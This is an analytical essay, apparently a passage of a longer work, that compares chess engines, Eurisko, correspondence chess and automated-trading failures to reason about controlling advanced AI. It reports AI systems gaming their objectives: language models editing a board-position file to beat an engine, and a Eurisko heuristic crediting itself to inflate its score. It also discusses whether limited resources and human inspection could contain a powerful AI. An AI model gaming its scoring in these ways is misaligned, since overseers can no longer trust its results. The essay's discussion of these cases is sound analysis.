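Wiener thought that nothing could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, giving the example of a clever Greek slave who in practice ran his Roman master's life. Chess engines have been far more skilled than their owners for two decades and have been entirely subservient. Their skill did not come with the traits that make a clever servant hard to manage.

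An engine chooses only among legal moves, and none of these sends a message, spends money or copies a file. If its owner unplugs it during a winning game, it loses its chance to win, so a planner that understood the situation might have a reason to interfere. But the engine's search covers only positions on the board, so it can't take being unplugged into account.

An ordinary engine also can't pursue a plan that takes longer than one game, because it normally starts every game with the same program and weights. Samuel's learner did carry something over from game to game, as modern programs do during training, but only a better way of judging positions. Developers can also test a new version for as long as they like before anyone uses it.

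The engine's speed doesn't make it harder to control either, because it has to wait for its opponent after each move, and its owner can stop playing at any point. Programs that trade shares don't have to pause like this between trades.

People therefore kept control of chess engines without understanding their moves or giving them good values, because an engine can do only a narrow range of things. This protection depends on how people set up the game. For example, some recent language models that were given access to a computer's files and told to beat a strong engine altered the file that recorded the position.

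### Eurisko and the rules of a war game

A program called Eurisko came closer to Wiener's war game. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote it around 1980 to discover heuristics, or rules of thumb, and improve them, including the ones it used to make discoveries. He applied it to a tournament based on the role-playing game *Traveller*. Each entrant had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, under a thick book of rules about armour, weapons, engines and fuel. The fleets fought one another.

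There were far too many possible fleets for anyone to check them all, so experienced players narrowed the choice by borrowing ideas from real navies. Eurisko instead simulated battles, kept the designs that won and looked for patterns in them. The fleet that Lenat entered in 1981 was mostly slow ships with many small weapons. The other players thought it looked absurd, but it won the tournament.

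The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko's fleet won again. The new rules rewarded manoeuvrability, and damaged ships made the whole fleet less mobile, so Eurisko sank its own damaged ships. The rules allowed this, but few real admirals would consider it, because real ships have crews, and the scoring gave crews no value. Wiener had described a machine that would win a war game on points at the expense of what people care about, and Eurisko's tactic was a harmless example.

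Eurisko also produced a heuristic that exploited Lenat's scoring system. The program gave each heuristic a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat noticed that the worth of one new heuristic had risen almost to the maximum. He found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program found something valuable.

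Eurisko's victories depended on human help. In a 1983 article, Lenat described going through the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removing heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable and rewarding those that seemed good. Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win, gave Eurisko the other 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. No one has independently measured this split, and inventors have some reason to be generous to their own programs, so the human share may well have been larger.

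The collaboration also explains why the program posed no danger. Eurisko proposed fleets, and a person read the proposals, threw out the bad ones and decided what to enter. The owner of the bottle factory failed to carry out this kind of slow, regular inspection. The organisers were in a weaker position because they saw only the finished fleet. Rewriting the rules didn't help them, because the program could search the new rules too. They finally made it known that they would end the tournament if Lenat entered a third time, and he withdrew.

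### How much skill makes up for fewer pieces

People often argue that they could contain a powerful AI, even one much cleverer than they are, because it would start with few resources. Chess offers a rough test of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, since a stronger player can give odds by starting with fewer pieces.

A top chess player can lose to an engine that gives up a small advantage, but a weaker grandmaster can win if the advantage is large enough. In January 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2½–1½ in a four-game match. Komodo gave up a pawn in each of the first two games, a rook for a knight in the third, and several free moves at the start of the fourth. In 2020 David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster well below the world's elite, beat Komodo 5–1 in a six-game match in which the engine started each game without one of its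 knights.

Under the Elo formula, Smerdon's five points out of six correspond to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(5), or about 280 points. With all its pieces, Komodo was roughly 900 points stronger than he was, so the missing knight was worth well over 1,000 rating points in this match. This estimate is very rough, because six games are few and engine ratings don't compare exactly with human ones. Still, it shows that one piece can outweigh a skill gap larger than the one between a grandmaster and an ordinary club player.

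Later engines did better with the same handicap. Volunteers trained special versions of Leela Chess Zero for odds games, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Other versions start without a queen and still beat many amateurs. The improvement came partly from treating the opponent as fallible. Minimax assumes perfect replies, so an ordinary engine that is a knight down rates every line as bad and has no particular reason to prefer one in which a human is likely to go wrong. The odds versions of Leela keep the position complicated and avoid exchanges that would make the human's task easier.

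Wiener had argued in 1960 that there is no reason to suppose the best move against a perfect opponent is also the best against a limited one. Admiral Nelson took risks that would have been foolish against an equally skilled navy, because he knew from the record how inexperienced the enemy's crews were. If he had assumed the best possible opponent, he would have faced a long and indecisive war.

How much missing material skill can make up for in odds games therefore depends on how often the weaker player makes mistakes, and so on how much time that player has to think. It also depends on whether the stronger player has prepared for odds games, so a result like Smerdon's shows what one engine could do in 2020, not the most that skill could do. Skill can't overcome every material deficit, though. A player with only a king can't checkmate anyone and can at best draw.

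### From the board to the world

Chess may overstate or understate what skill can achieve elsewhere. It may overstate it because a chess player sees the whole position and knows exactly what every move will do. An engine can easily test a plan in its own search before committing to it. Building a factory or curing a disease requires experiments, which take time and equipment that cleverness can only partly replace. An agent with few resources in the real world may also lack information, and calculation can't supply facts that nobody has collected.

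On the other hand, a chess player who starts without a knight has very few ways to regain it, and can't borrow pieces or recruit the opponent's. Outside chess, a skilled person who starts with little can earn money, win allies or deceive rivals, so an early shortage of resources may matter much less. A chess engine must also take turns, whereas in many real contests the faster side can act several times before the slower side responds.

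People also have more options outside chess. Smerdon had to beat Komodo alone, by legal moves, from the position on the board. The organisers of the *Traveller* tournament could change the rules or cancel the event, and a factory owner can call in an accountant. Whether such options are enough depends on whether people notice the problem while they can still act and whether the machine has ways to stop them, both of which Wiener asked about. The odds games measure neither, because anyone can see when a chess game is going badly and the engine can't prevent the human player from quitting.

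## What happened to chess players once machines were stronger?

People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them, and the best players now make better moves than their predecessors did. But they are no longer the final authority on what a good move is. For some years a person working with an engine could still improve on its choices, but by the early 2020s this was very rare. Professional chess now depends less on finding the best moves and more on staging contests between people under rules that ban engines.

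### Who decides what a good move is

In *When machines take over*, the sociologist Fabian Anicker (2025) studied how engines changed professional chess. He followed forums, interviews and talks by grandmasters, and analysed about 271 hours of transcribed commentary, or 2.2 million words, from five world championships and six Candidates tournaments between 2013 and 2024. The Candidates tournament decides who challenges for the world title. Anicker used software to find how commentators talked about engines, computers and humans, then read the key passages closely.

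Throughout the period, commentators talked about engines as if they had minds. They used phrases like "the computer says" 158 times, although an engine usually produces only moves and numbers. Anicker thinks this is a sensible shorthand. He found that what changed was how much authority engines had. He calls a system a weak agent if people merely find it useful to describe it as having plans, and a strong agent if they also let it judge how well others are doing. In the 1990s, players trusted engines mainly in positions that needed a lot of calculation, and they gave most weight to the joint verdict of a grandmaster and an engine. Anicker argues that engines have been the only strong agents in judging moves since engines with learned evaluation arrived around 2017.

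Players now measure a game by its "accuracy", which is how closely the moves match those an engine recommends. A mistake is a move that lowers the engine's evaluation, and a blunder lowers it more. When commentators praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they say it is good "practically speaking" (24 times in the transcripts) or "from a human point of view" (5 times). A player may still reject an engine's line as too complicated, but one grandmaster from the world's top 20 says humans can no longer correct an engine's analysis.

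These phrases are rare in such a large body of text, and Anicker gives only totals rather than a trend. The claim that authority shifted around 2017 therefore depends largely on one researcher's reading of the passages. The accuracy score is better evidence because it is a public convention that players adopted only recently and that makes the engine the standard by definition.

Stronger engines also changed what players have to know. Professionals memorise long opening sequences that engines have worked out, and often don't understand the positions they reach. One French grandmaster was playing his favourite opening when, 18 moves in, his opponent sacrificed a piece, an idea prepared with a computer. Some players choose a slightly inferior move early on to avoid their opponent's computer preparation. Experience of older games counts for less, which helps younger players. Gukesh Dommaraju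 became the youngest world champion ever in 2024, at 18.

### New jobs and new powers

In 2013 the official commentators on the world championship worked without engines, and any viewer with a laptop could refute their analysis. The following year, broadcasters compromised by putting a bar beside the board that shows which side the engine prefers and by how much, but not its recommended move. Commentators can see from the bar that something important has happened, but they have to work out what. Anicker concludes that people and machines now do the commentary together.

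The evaluation bar also made chess easier to watch. A spectator who can't follow the game can see the bar jump when a champion blunders, and the camera can cut to the player's face. Online platforms built on this with faster games, heart-rate monitors and a booth where players tell the audience their plans during the game. Some people who aren't especially strong players now make a living presenting games with an engine's help. One of the world's best players said during a Candidates tournament that he wouldn't be playing if he couldn't make videos about his games.

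Power moved towards whoever controlled the audience. Chess.com, the largest platform, runs its own tournaments and employs its own commentators, and so rivals FIDE, the world chess federation. Magnus Carlsen, who is closely affiliated with the platform, chose not to defend the world title after FIDE declined to adopt a format with more games and faster play. Engines were only part of the cause, since video streaming was growing at the same time and would probably have changed chess anyway. Still, chess shows that professionals can lose authority to machines while their audiences and prize money grow.

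### Human–computer teams

After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov tried putting the human and the computer on the same side. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player free to consult a computer during the game. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, the match ended 3–3. The machines prevented tactical blunders on both sides, which cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

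*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes this format, called Advanced Chess, from the later freestyle format, in which teams known as centaurs could combine several people and several engines. In a 2005 freestyle tournament on the site Playchess, strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once and skilfully directed them to examine the right positions in depth. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a poor one.

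One tournament can't establish a general law, but the result makes sense because the people in these teams usually did a job that an amateur can learn to do well. According to economist Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human usually contributed little chess judgement and instead decided which program to trust when two disagreed.

A team can always play the engine's move, so it becomes weaker than the engine only by overruling it. Suppose the player is right with probability *p* when overruling the engine, and that a good change gains *g* while a bad one loses *l*. Overruling the engine helps on average only if

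*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

If being right gains as much as being wrong loses, the player has to be right more than half the time to gain overall. This gets harder as engines improve, because they make fewer of the errors a person could spot.

Estimates of when people stopped improving the play of chess engines differ by more than a decade. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* puts the human advantage in a 90-minute game at about 2008 and describes it as disappearing. Anicker dates the end to the arrival of deep learning, and Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) drew the same conclusion from the AlphaZero paper. A writer in ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argued instead that a human with a dedicated machine, endgame databases and deeply researched openings was still the strongest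 player, and that AlphaZero would have struggled to win one game against such a team.

Nobody settled the question with a proper match, because the freestyle format was fading. Ozymandias (2019), a contributor to a forum for freestyle players, lists the last two large events as taking place in 2014 and 2017, each with a $20,000 prize fund. Better evidence comes from a much older form of chess that still allows engines.

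### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines, databases and books. Its world championship is therefore a long-running contest between human–computer teams. According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, the share of drawn games in the finals has risen steeply.

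| World championship final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 35.8% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The dip in draws in the 32nd final is misleading, because one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games. The other 16 players drew at least 116 of their 120 games against each other. The 34th final began in December 2024, and by August 2026 players had finished 54% of the games, all of them draws, according to Tani (2026), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

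Two teams that make no serious errors will usually draw, whoever finds the moves, so draws don't directly measure what the human adds. But if some players still had much better judgement than others, they would win games, and they now hardly ever do.

Jon Edwards won the final of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) explains that until a few years earlier, a hard-working player could still beat opponents who had engines. In one game, Edwards rejected the only move given in a 2014 opening book. Engines rated that move highly because it won a pawn, but it led to a certain draw. Edwards found a different move whose advantage lay too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion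 with a new twelfth move that he had prepared before the game. People and machines had missed it because it seems at first to lose a piece. He attributes the end of such wins to engines with neural networks. In one game of the final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to provoke a single pawn advance, but the game still ended in a draw.

The table suggests a slower process than Edwards describes. Draws already made up more than half the games in the final that began in 1999, and they made up 90% in the final that ended in 2018, two years before Stockfish adopted a neural network. Human help most likely became less valuable over about two decades and stayed useful longest where people had the most time to think. By the mid-2010s it probably made no difference in a game of an hour or two, but in correspondence chess an exceptional researcher could still find an occasional win until about 2020.

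*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports a general lesson that the writer Gwern Branwen drew from chess: no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years, because the human would soon be only a liability. A commenter objected that one can't generalise so easily from a game with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that in that case Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess either, when human–machine teams ("centaurs") were winning. The reply is fair, and chess offers no support for the view that such teams will stay ahead of machines. But the chess timetable is also a poor guide to work in which people have information that the machine lacks.

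### Did engines make people better at chess?

People who can't improve on an engine's moves may still learn from them. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared moves from professional games with an engine's choices. It covered more than 1.6 million moves from over 24,000 games played between 1890 and 2014, according to a media release on Scimex, a science news service. The quality of play rose over the whole period and fastest in the 1990s, when strong chess programs reached home computers.

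The improvement correlated more with players' year of birth than with the calendar year. Each generation did better than the last and peaked younger. If engines had simply given everyone better information in, say, 1998, players of all ages should have improved together. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* points out that progress sped up for players born after about 1980, who were still learning when strong programs became available at home.

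This fits the idea that a generation learned to play from engines, but does not prove it. The internet and databases of millions of games spread in the same years, and either could have had the same effect. Strittmatter and colleagues call the shift only "potentially" a result of digital changes in training. The measure also has a problem, because a player who trains with an engine may pick up its preferences between moves that are about equally good, and would then score higher without playing better.

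*Computers and chess masters* found a much smaller effect in 11.6 million moves from games by leading players between 1985 and 2021. From 1995 to 2010, the share of best moves rose by only about 2% among the top 20 players, compared with over 8% for the world champions and their opponents whom Strittmatter and colleagues studied. Only the top juniors improved suddenly, around 1999. Elite players showed no visible gain from neural-network engines, and their play got considerably worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster games and the pandemic. The quality of top players' moves rose roughly in step with the strength of engines, but anything else that increased over those decades would show the same pattern, and Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence on the 1990s "largely circumstantial".

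Comparisons between people with and without engines are more convincing. *Computers and chess masters* cites a study of the 1980s, when West German players could buy chess computers and Soviet players mostly could not. The West Germans improved more, and the benefit went to players weaker than the machines. The two countries differed in many other ways, but a second comparison, from Go, is less affected by such differences. When a free Go engine appeared in 2017, professional players soon made better moves, while players doing military service in the Korean army, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly. So engines can make people better, mainly when people still have a lot to learn from them.

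### Keeping engines out

People now worry that chess players are secretly getting help from computers, the reverse of Kasparov's suspicion in 1997 that a human had secretly helped Deep Blue. At in-person tournaments, FIDE's rules forbid players to carry phones in the playing area, and a player who does normally loses the game. Online sites can't search players, so they analyse the moves and calculate how likely an honest player would be to find them.

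Suppose a player normally chooses the engine's top move half the time in difficult positions, and then does so in 32 out of 40. If the choices are independent, the chance of an honest player doing at least that well is about 1 in 11,000. A site that checks a million honest performances a day would still see about 90 results this good by luck, so it needs a pattern over several games, or other evidence, before it can fairly ban anyone. Careful cheats are also hard to catch this way, because a grandmaster who looks at an engine once, at the critical moment, leaves almost no statistical trace.

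The policing is imperfect, but human chess needs it. Correspondence chess allows engines, and people still enter its tournaments. Tani reports that 221 players started the world championship preliminaries in 2026, and that entries for that stage rose by about 23% in a year. Entries for the tournaments in which players earn titles fell from 1,086 players in 2024 to 1,000 in 2025. To get more decisive games, the federation is experimenting with openings that favour one side, according to *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), a thread on a computer-chess forum. Engine championships had already adopted such openings.

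### Why people still watch people

People kept playing chess after 1997. The psychologist Tom Stafford says that more people play than ever before, though he gives no figures, and that the human world championship has a larger audience than it used to. In November 2018, Wilkenfeld noted in *The New Atlantis*, the chess world watched Carlsen defend the title in London while much stronger engines played one another online. Stafford concludes that "sheer performance is not what gives something meaning". He says spectators value the effort of particular people and players enjoy getting better, and he expects live music and novels to survive for the same reason.

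People often compare chess, which survived stronger machines, with running, which survived the car. Kasparov calls the analogy spurious, because cars don't help people run faster but chess engines do affect how people play. This difference strengthens the hopeful case in one way, since players can also learn from the engines that beat them. But it also means that chess has to work much harder than athletics to enforce its rule against machine help, because using an engine is much easier to hide than using a car.

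The main limit of this lesson is that chess audiences pay for the contest itself, while most work is bought for its output. The buyer of that output has no reason to exclude a machine that produces it better or more cheaply. Anicker illustrates this distinction with radiology, where patients want an accurate diagnosis and don't need to identify with whoever makes it. He expects people to keep a central place in sport, art, religion and friendship, but to find that much harder in fields that society values for their results. He adds that people can keep their place for longer where skill is hard to measure, as in journalism, because they can dispute that the machine is better.

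Engines have largely taken over the parts of chess that people valued for their output. Grandmasters used to be the authorities on openings, and rival schools argued about the principles of good play. Now everyone consults the same few programs. A talented child once needed a professional trainer from an early age, but Kasparov wrote in 2010 that software could provide a top-level opponent at home. The parts that survived best were those people valued because a human was doing them. Stafford is right that an activity can keep its meaning after machines surpass people at it, but people can earn a living from it only if someone wants to pay for the human version.

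### Mathematics as a current test

Mathematics is a good test of whether the chess pattern carries over, because people do it for love and are also paid for results. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating such problems as a benchmark.

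Other mathematicians had already made similar arguments. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explains why he helped write the Leiden Declaration, a call to protect the discipline's independence, and describes its primary goal as expanding human understanding. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls what machines produce the "residue" of mathematical work, not its product. Anicker had predicted this kind of response the year before, writing that as machines improve, people may redefine a practice to put the human contribution at its centre.

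The mathematicians could still be right, because they can't delegate their own understanding of a proof, just as chess players can't delegate the enjoyment of a game. One mathematician quoted by the University of Edinburgh compares ideas to children who need years of nurture, and works on them without AI. Other mathematicians can also choose to work this way.

Professional mathematics is less like chess, however. No rule keeps machines out, and few people would want to reject a correct proof because a machine found it. The community is still arguing about credit. The Leiden Declaration reserves it for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Chess players also still had something to compete for as Stockfish improved, because every game starts afresh.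 Once a machine has solved a famous mathematical problem, people can still study the proof or look for a better one, but they can no longer be the first to solve it.

The Fields medallists' statement suggests that the chess pattern won't carry over automatically to mathematics. Chess organisers could keep human contests by excluding engines, whereas the medallists have to persuade companies, universities and funders that understanding is worth paying for when a machine can supply the answer. Their case is strong where the buyer needs people who understand, as in teaching or deciding which questions to ask. But if the buyer only wants to know whether a statement is true, the mathematician's position is closer to the radiologist's than to the grandmaster's.

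## How did automated trading go wrong?

Automated trading has failed mostly when simple programs followed their instructions in conditions nobody had planned for. Official investigations describe three American cases in detail. In October 1987, rules for selling shares as prices fell helped turn a bad week into a crash. On 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, after one fund set a program to sell without regard to price. On 1 August 2012, old code at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

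### What trading programs do better than people

Trading programs react fast enough to profit from arbitrage, and they are also better than people at quoting prices. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same stock at the same time, say at $20.00 and $20.01, and earns the difference. Whenever the market moves, the market maker has to change both offers before somebody faster trades at the old price. A program can do this for hundreds of stocks simultaneously.

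Large investors also use programs to split their orders. A pension fund that tries to sell a million shares at once will run out of buyers at the current price and push the price down. A program can instead sell the shares in small batches over several hours.

Most early programs did these jobs using rules that a person could write in a few lines, such as "sell when the price falls to $19". Many followed a fixed rule without comparing alternatives, so they weren't optimisers.

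### October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. President Reagan appointed a commission under the banker Nicholas Brady to investigate, and its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) attributed a leading role in the crash to a strategy called portfolio insurance.

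Portfolio insurance was meant for pension funds and other institutions that wanted to profit from a rising market but limit their losses in a falling one. They could have bought put options, which give the owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Portfolio insurance imitated a put option by selling as the market fell and buying back as it rose. This costs less than real options if prices turn out calmer than the sellers of options had allowed for. Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, by a member of the task force's staff, admits that the strategy seems stupid because it means selling low and buying high.

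Computer models calculated how much of a portfolio to hold in shares at each price level. Insurers usually adjusted by trading stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a standard basket of shares, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares.

This was a sensible plan for one fund, but each fund's selling lowered prices and so triggered more selling by the others. The task force reported that a typical model called for selling over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, or roughly 2% for every 1%. If insurers looked after $60 billion of shares, they would therefore sell about $1.2 billion after a 1% fall. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it takes $2.4 billion of sales to push the market down by 1%. If bad news lowers prices by 2%, the insurers sell $2.4 billion, which lowers prices by another 1%. They then sell $1.2 billion more, which takes off another 0.5%,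 and so on:

total fall = 2% + 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 4%

More generally, if every 1% fall triggers enough selling to lower prices by a further *r*%, an initial fall of *d* grows to *d*/(1 − *r*). Here *r* is 1.2/2.4, or 0.5, so the fall doubles. The value of *r* depends on how many investors use the strategy.

| Shares under portfolio insurance | Sales after a 1% fall | *r* | Final size of a 2% fall |
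|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $0.3 billion | 0.125 | 2.3% |
| $60 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.5 | 4% |
| $90 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.75 | 8% |
| $120 billion | $2.4 billion | 1 | No limit |

The task force estimated the true figure at $60–90 billion, after it had more than quadrupled during 1987. In this model, a strategy that hardly affected the market in January could double or quadruple a fall by October, even though no fund had changed its rule. Real markets also have investors who buy when shares look cheap, so the last row overstates the effect. But these investors may wait if they expect more forced selling.

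The fall began on Wednesday 14 October with news of a US trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than traders expected and a bill to remove tax advantages from company takeovers. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%. To follow their models, the insurers needed to have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that these sales were coming, so they sold first and planned to buy back at lower prices.

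On Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding market makers. Arbitrageurs spread the pressure to the New York Stock Exchange by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. In the afternoon, the exchange's electronic order system fell behind, some arbitrageurs stopped trading, and the futures market lost those buyers. Futures ended the day down 29%.

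The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". A market is liquid if people can sell quickly without moving the price much. Each fund had reason to think the futures market was liquid enough for its own sales, but the funds all needed to sell at once.

Critics doubt that portfolio insurance mattered so much, and the task force's own figures partly support them. Portfolio insurers made only about a tenth of the New York Stock Exchange's sales on Monday, and among large institutions, mutual funds sold more. London's market was already down 10% by midday, before New York opened, although some of the selling there came from American funds trying to sell before New York did. Share prices had also been very high relative to company profits that summer. The Dow then took almost two years to regain its August peak, which is hard to explain if forced selling was the only reason for the fall.

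The task force would reply that modest sales can move prices a great deal when the seller will accept any price. Only 3% of all US shares changed hands during those days, yet the market lost about $1 trillion in value. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash faster and deeper, though it probably didn't start it. Nobody can say how much it worsened the crash, because that depends on what other investors would have done without it.

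The 1987 crash is also only partly a case of automated trading. Models calculated how much to sell, but people passed on the instructions and could have refused. A mechanical rule can produce a feedback loop even when people carry it out.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, programs handled much of the trading themselves. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs investigated the crash jointly and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The agencies themselves expressed no view on the findings. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the executive summary, which gives the following sequence of events in New York time.

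Investors were already nervous about European government debt. The crash started in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, with each contract worth about $50,000. Buyers' waiting orders for the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which officials identified to the press as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

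The 9% rule is normally cautious, because it slows the sale when few people are trading. But volume counts every trade, including trades between dealers who don't want to keep what they buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If dealers then resell the same contracts to one another and volume rises to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new investor wants to own any.

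High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. From 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose only about 200. The investigators called this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and the waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of their value that morning.

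At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. People and programs could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until the exchange had set a new starting price by auction. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Individual shares were still in trouble. Many market makers had programs that paused automatically after a large price move so that a person could check what was happening. These people didn't know whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, or whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many market makers reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew from the market completely. Some went back to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

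Some orders to sell at any available price then met "stub quotes", offers that market makers post far from the real price because they are required to quote one. Some shares sold for a cent as a result, and others sold for $100,000. The Dow briefly lost nearly 1,000 points and US shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

By about 3:00, most shares were back at sensible prices, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. An investor who had sold at half price had to bear the loss, because a 50% drop was too small for the trade to be cancelled.

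### What caused the flash crash?

The Chicago exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed the importance of the big sale, arguing that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. Like the 9% rule, this comparison is misleading because volume includes contracts that dealers merely passed around. Comparing the sale with the amount that investors wanted to keep is more informative. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while longer-term buyers took about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales, so without it the two sides would have been roughly in balance.

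But the program sold its other 40,000 contracts in about six minutes after the pause, while prices were rising, so its selling alone can't have been enough to cause a crash. The number of ready buyers also mattered. That may be why the pause helped, though prices had fallen so far that they might have recovered anyway.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied the E-mini trades of every account on 6 May and the three days before. It separated high-frequency traders from slower market makers and compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. This relationship changed during the crash for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

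In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it", even though their trading pattern didn't change. When a price was about to move, these traders would quickly take the last few contracts available at the old price, which made the price move sooner. This makes little difference on a calm day, but it can make a fall worse when prices are all moving one way and few buyers are left.

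The official report's account of the E-mini drew partly on an early draft of the paper, so the paper shouldn't count as fully independent support for the report. Other analysts have challenged parts of that account. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program only placed orders that waited for a buyer and never sold at whatever price was on offer. If so, its selling was much less aggressive than the report implied. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, a later study of the program's trades found that only about half of its orders waited for a buyer.

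Five years after the crash, US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to it. His program placed large sell orders a little above the market price and kept moving them so that they were unlikely to trade. To other traders, the orders looked like heavy selling. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal in the US. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention.

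The guilty plea established that Sarao had deceived other traders, but not that his deception caused the crash. By the authorities' account, he turned the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without causing a crash. His fake orders may still have contributed to the crash by scaring off buyers earlier in the afternoon.

When the official report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), and that still seems right. There is good evidence that the big sale was a trigger, but no one knows whether it would have caused a crash in a market with more buyers, or whether another large order would have caused one that afternoon.

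### Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital is much easier to explain because it started inside one firm. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left the code in place. The feature had a counter that stopped it from sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If Power Peg were activated after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

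In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

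The scheme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling after each customer's order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 shares. By the time Knight stopped the router about 45 minutes later, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost over $460 million getting rid of these positions.

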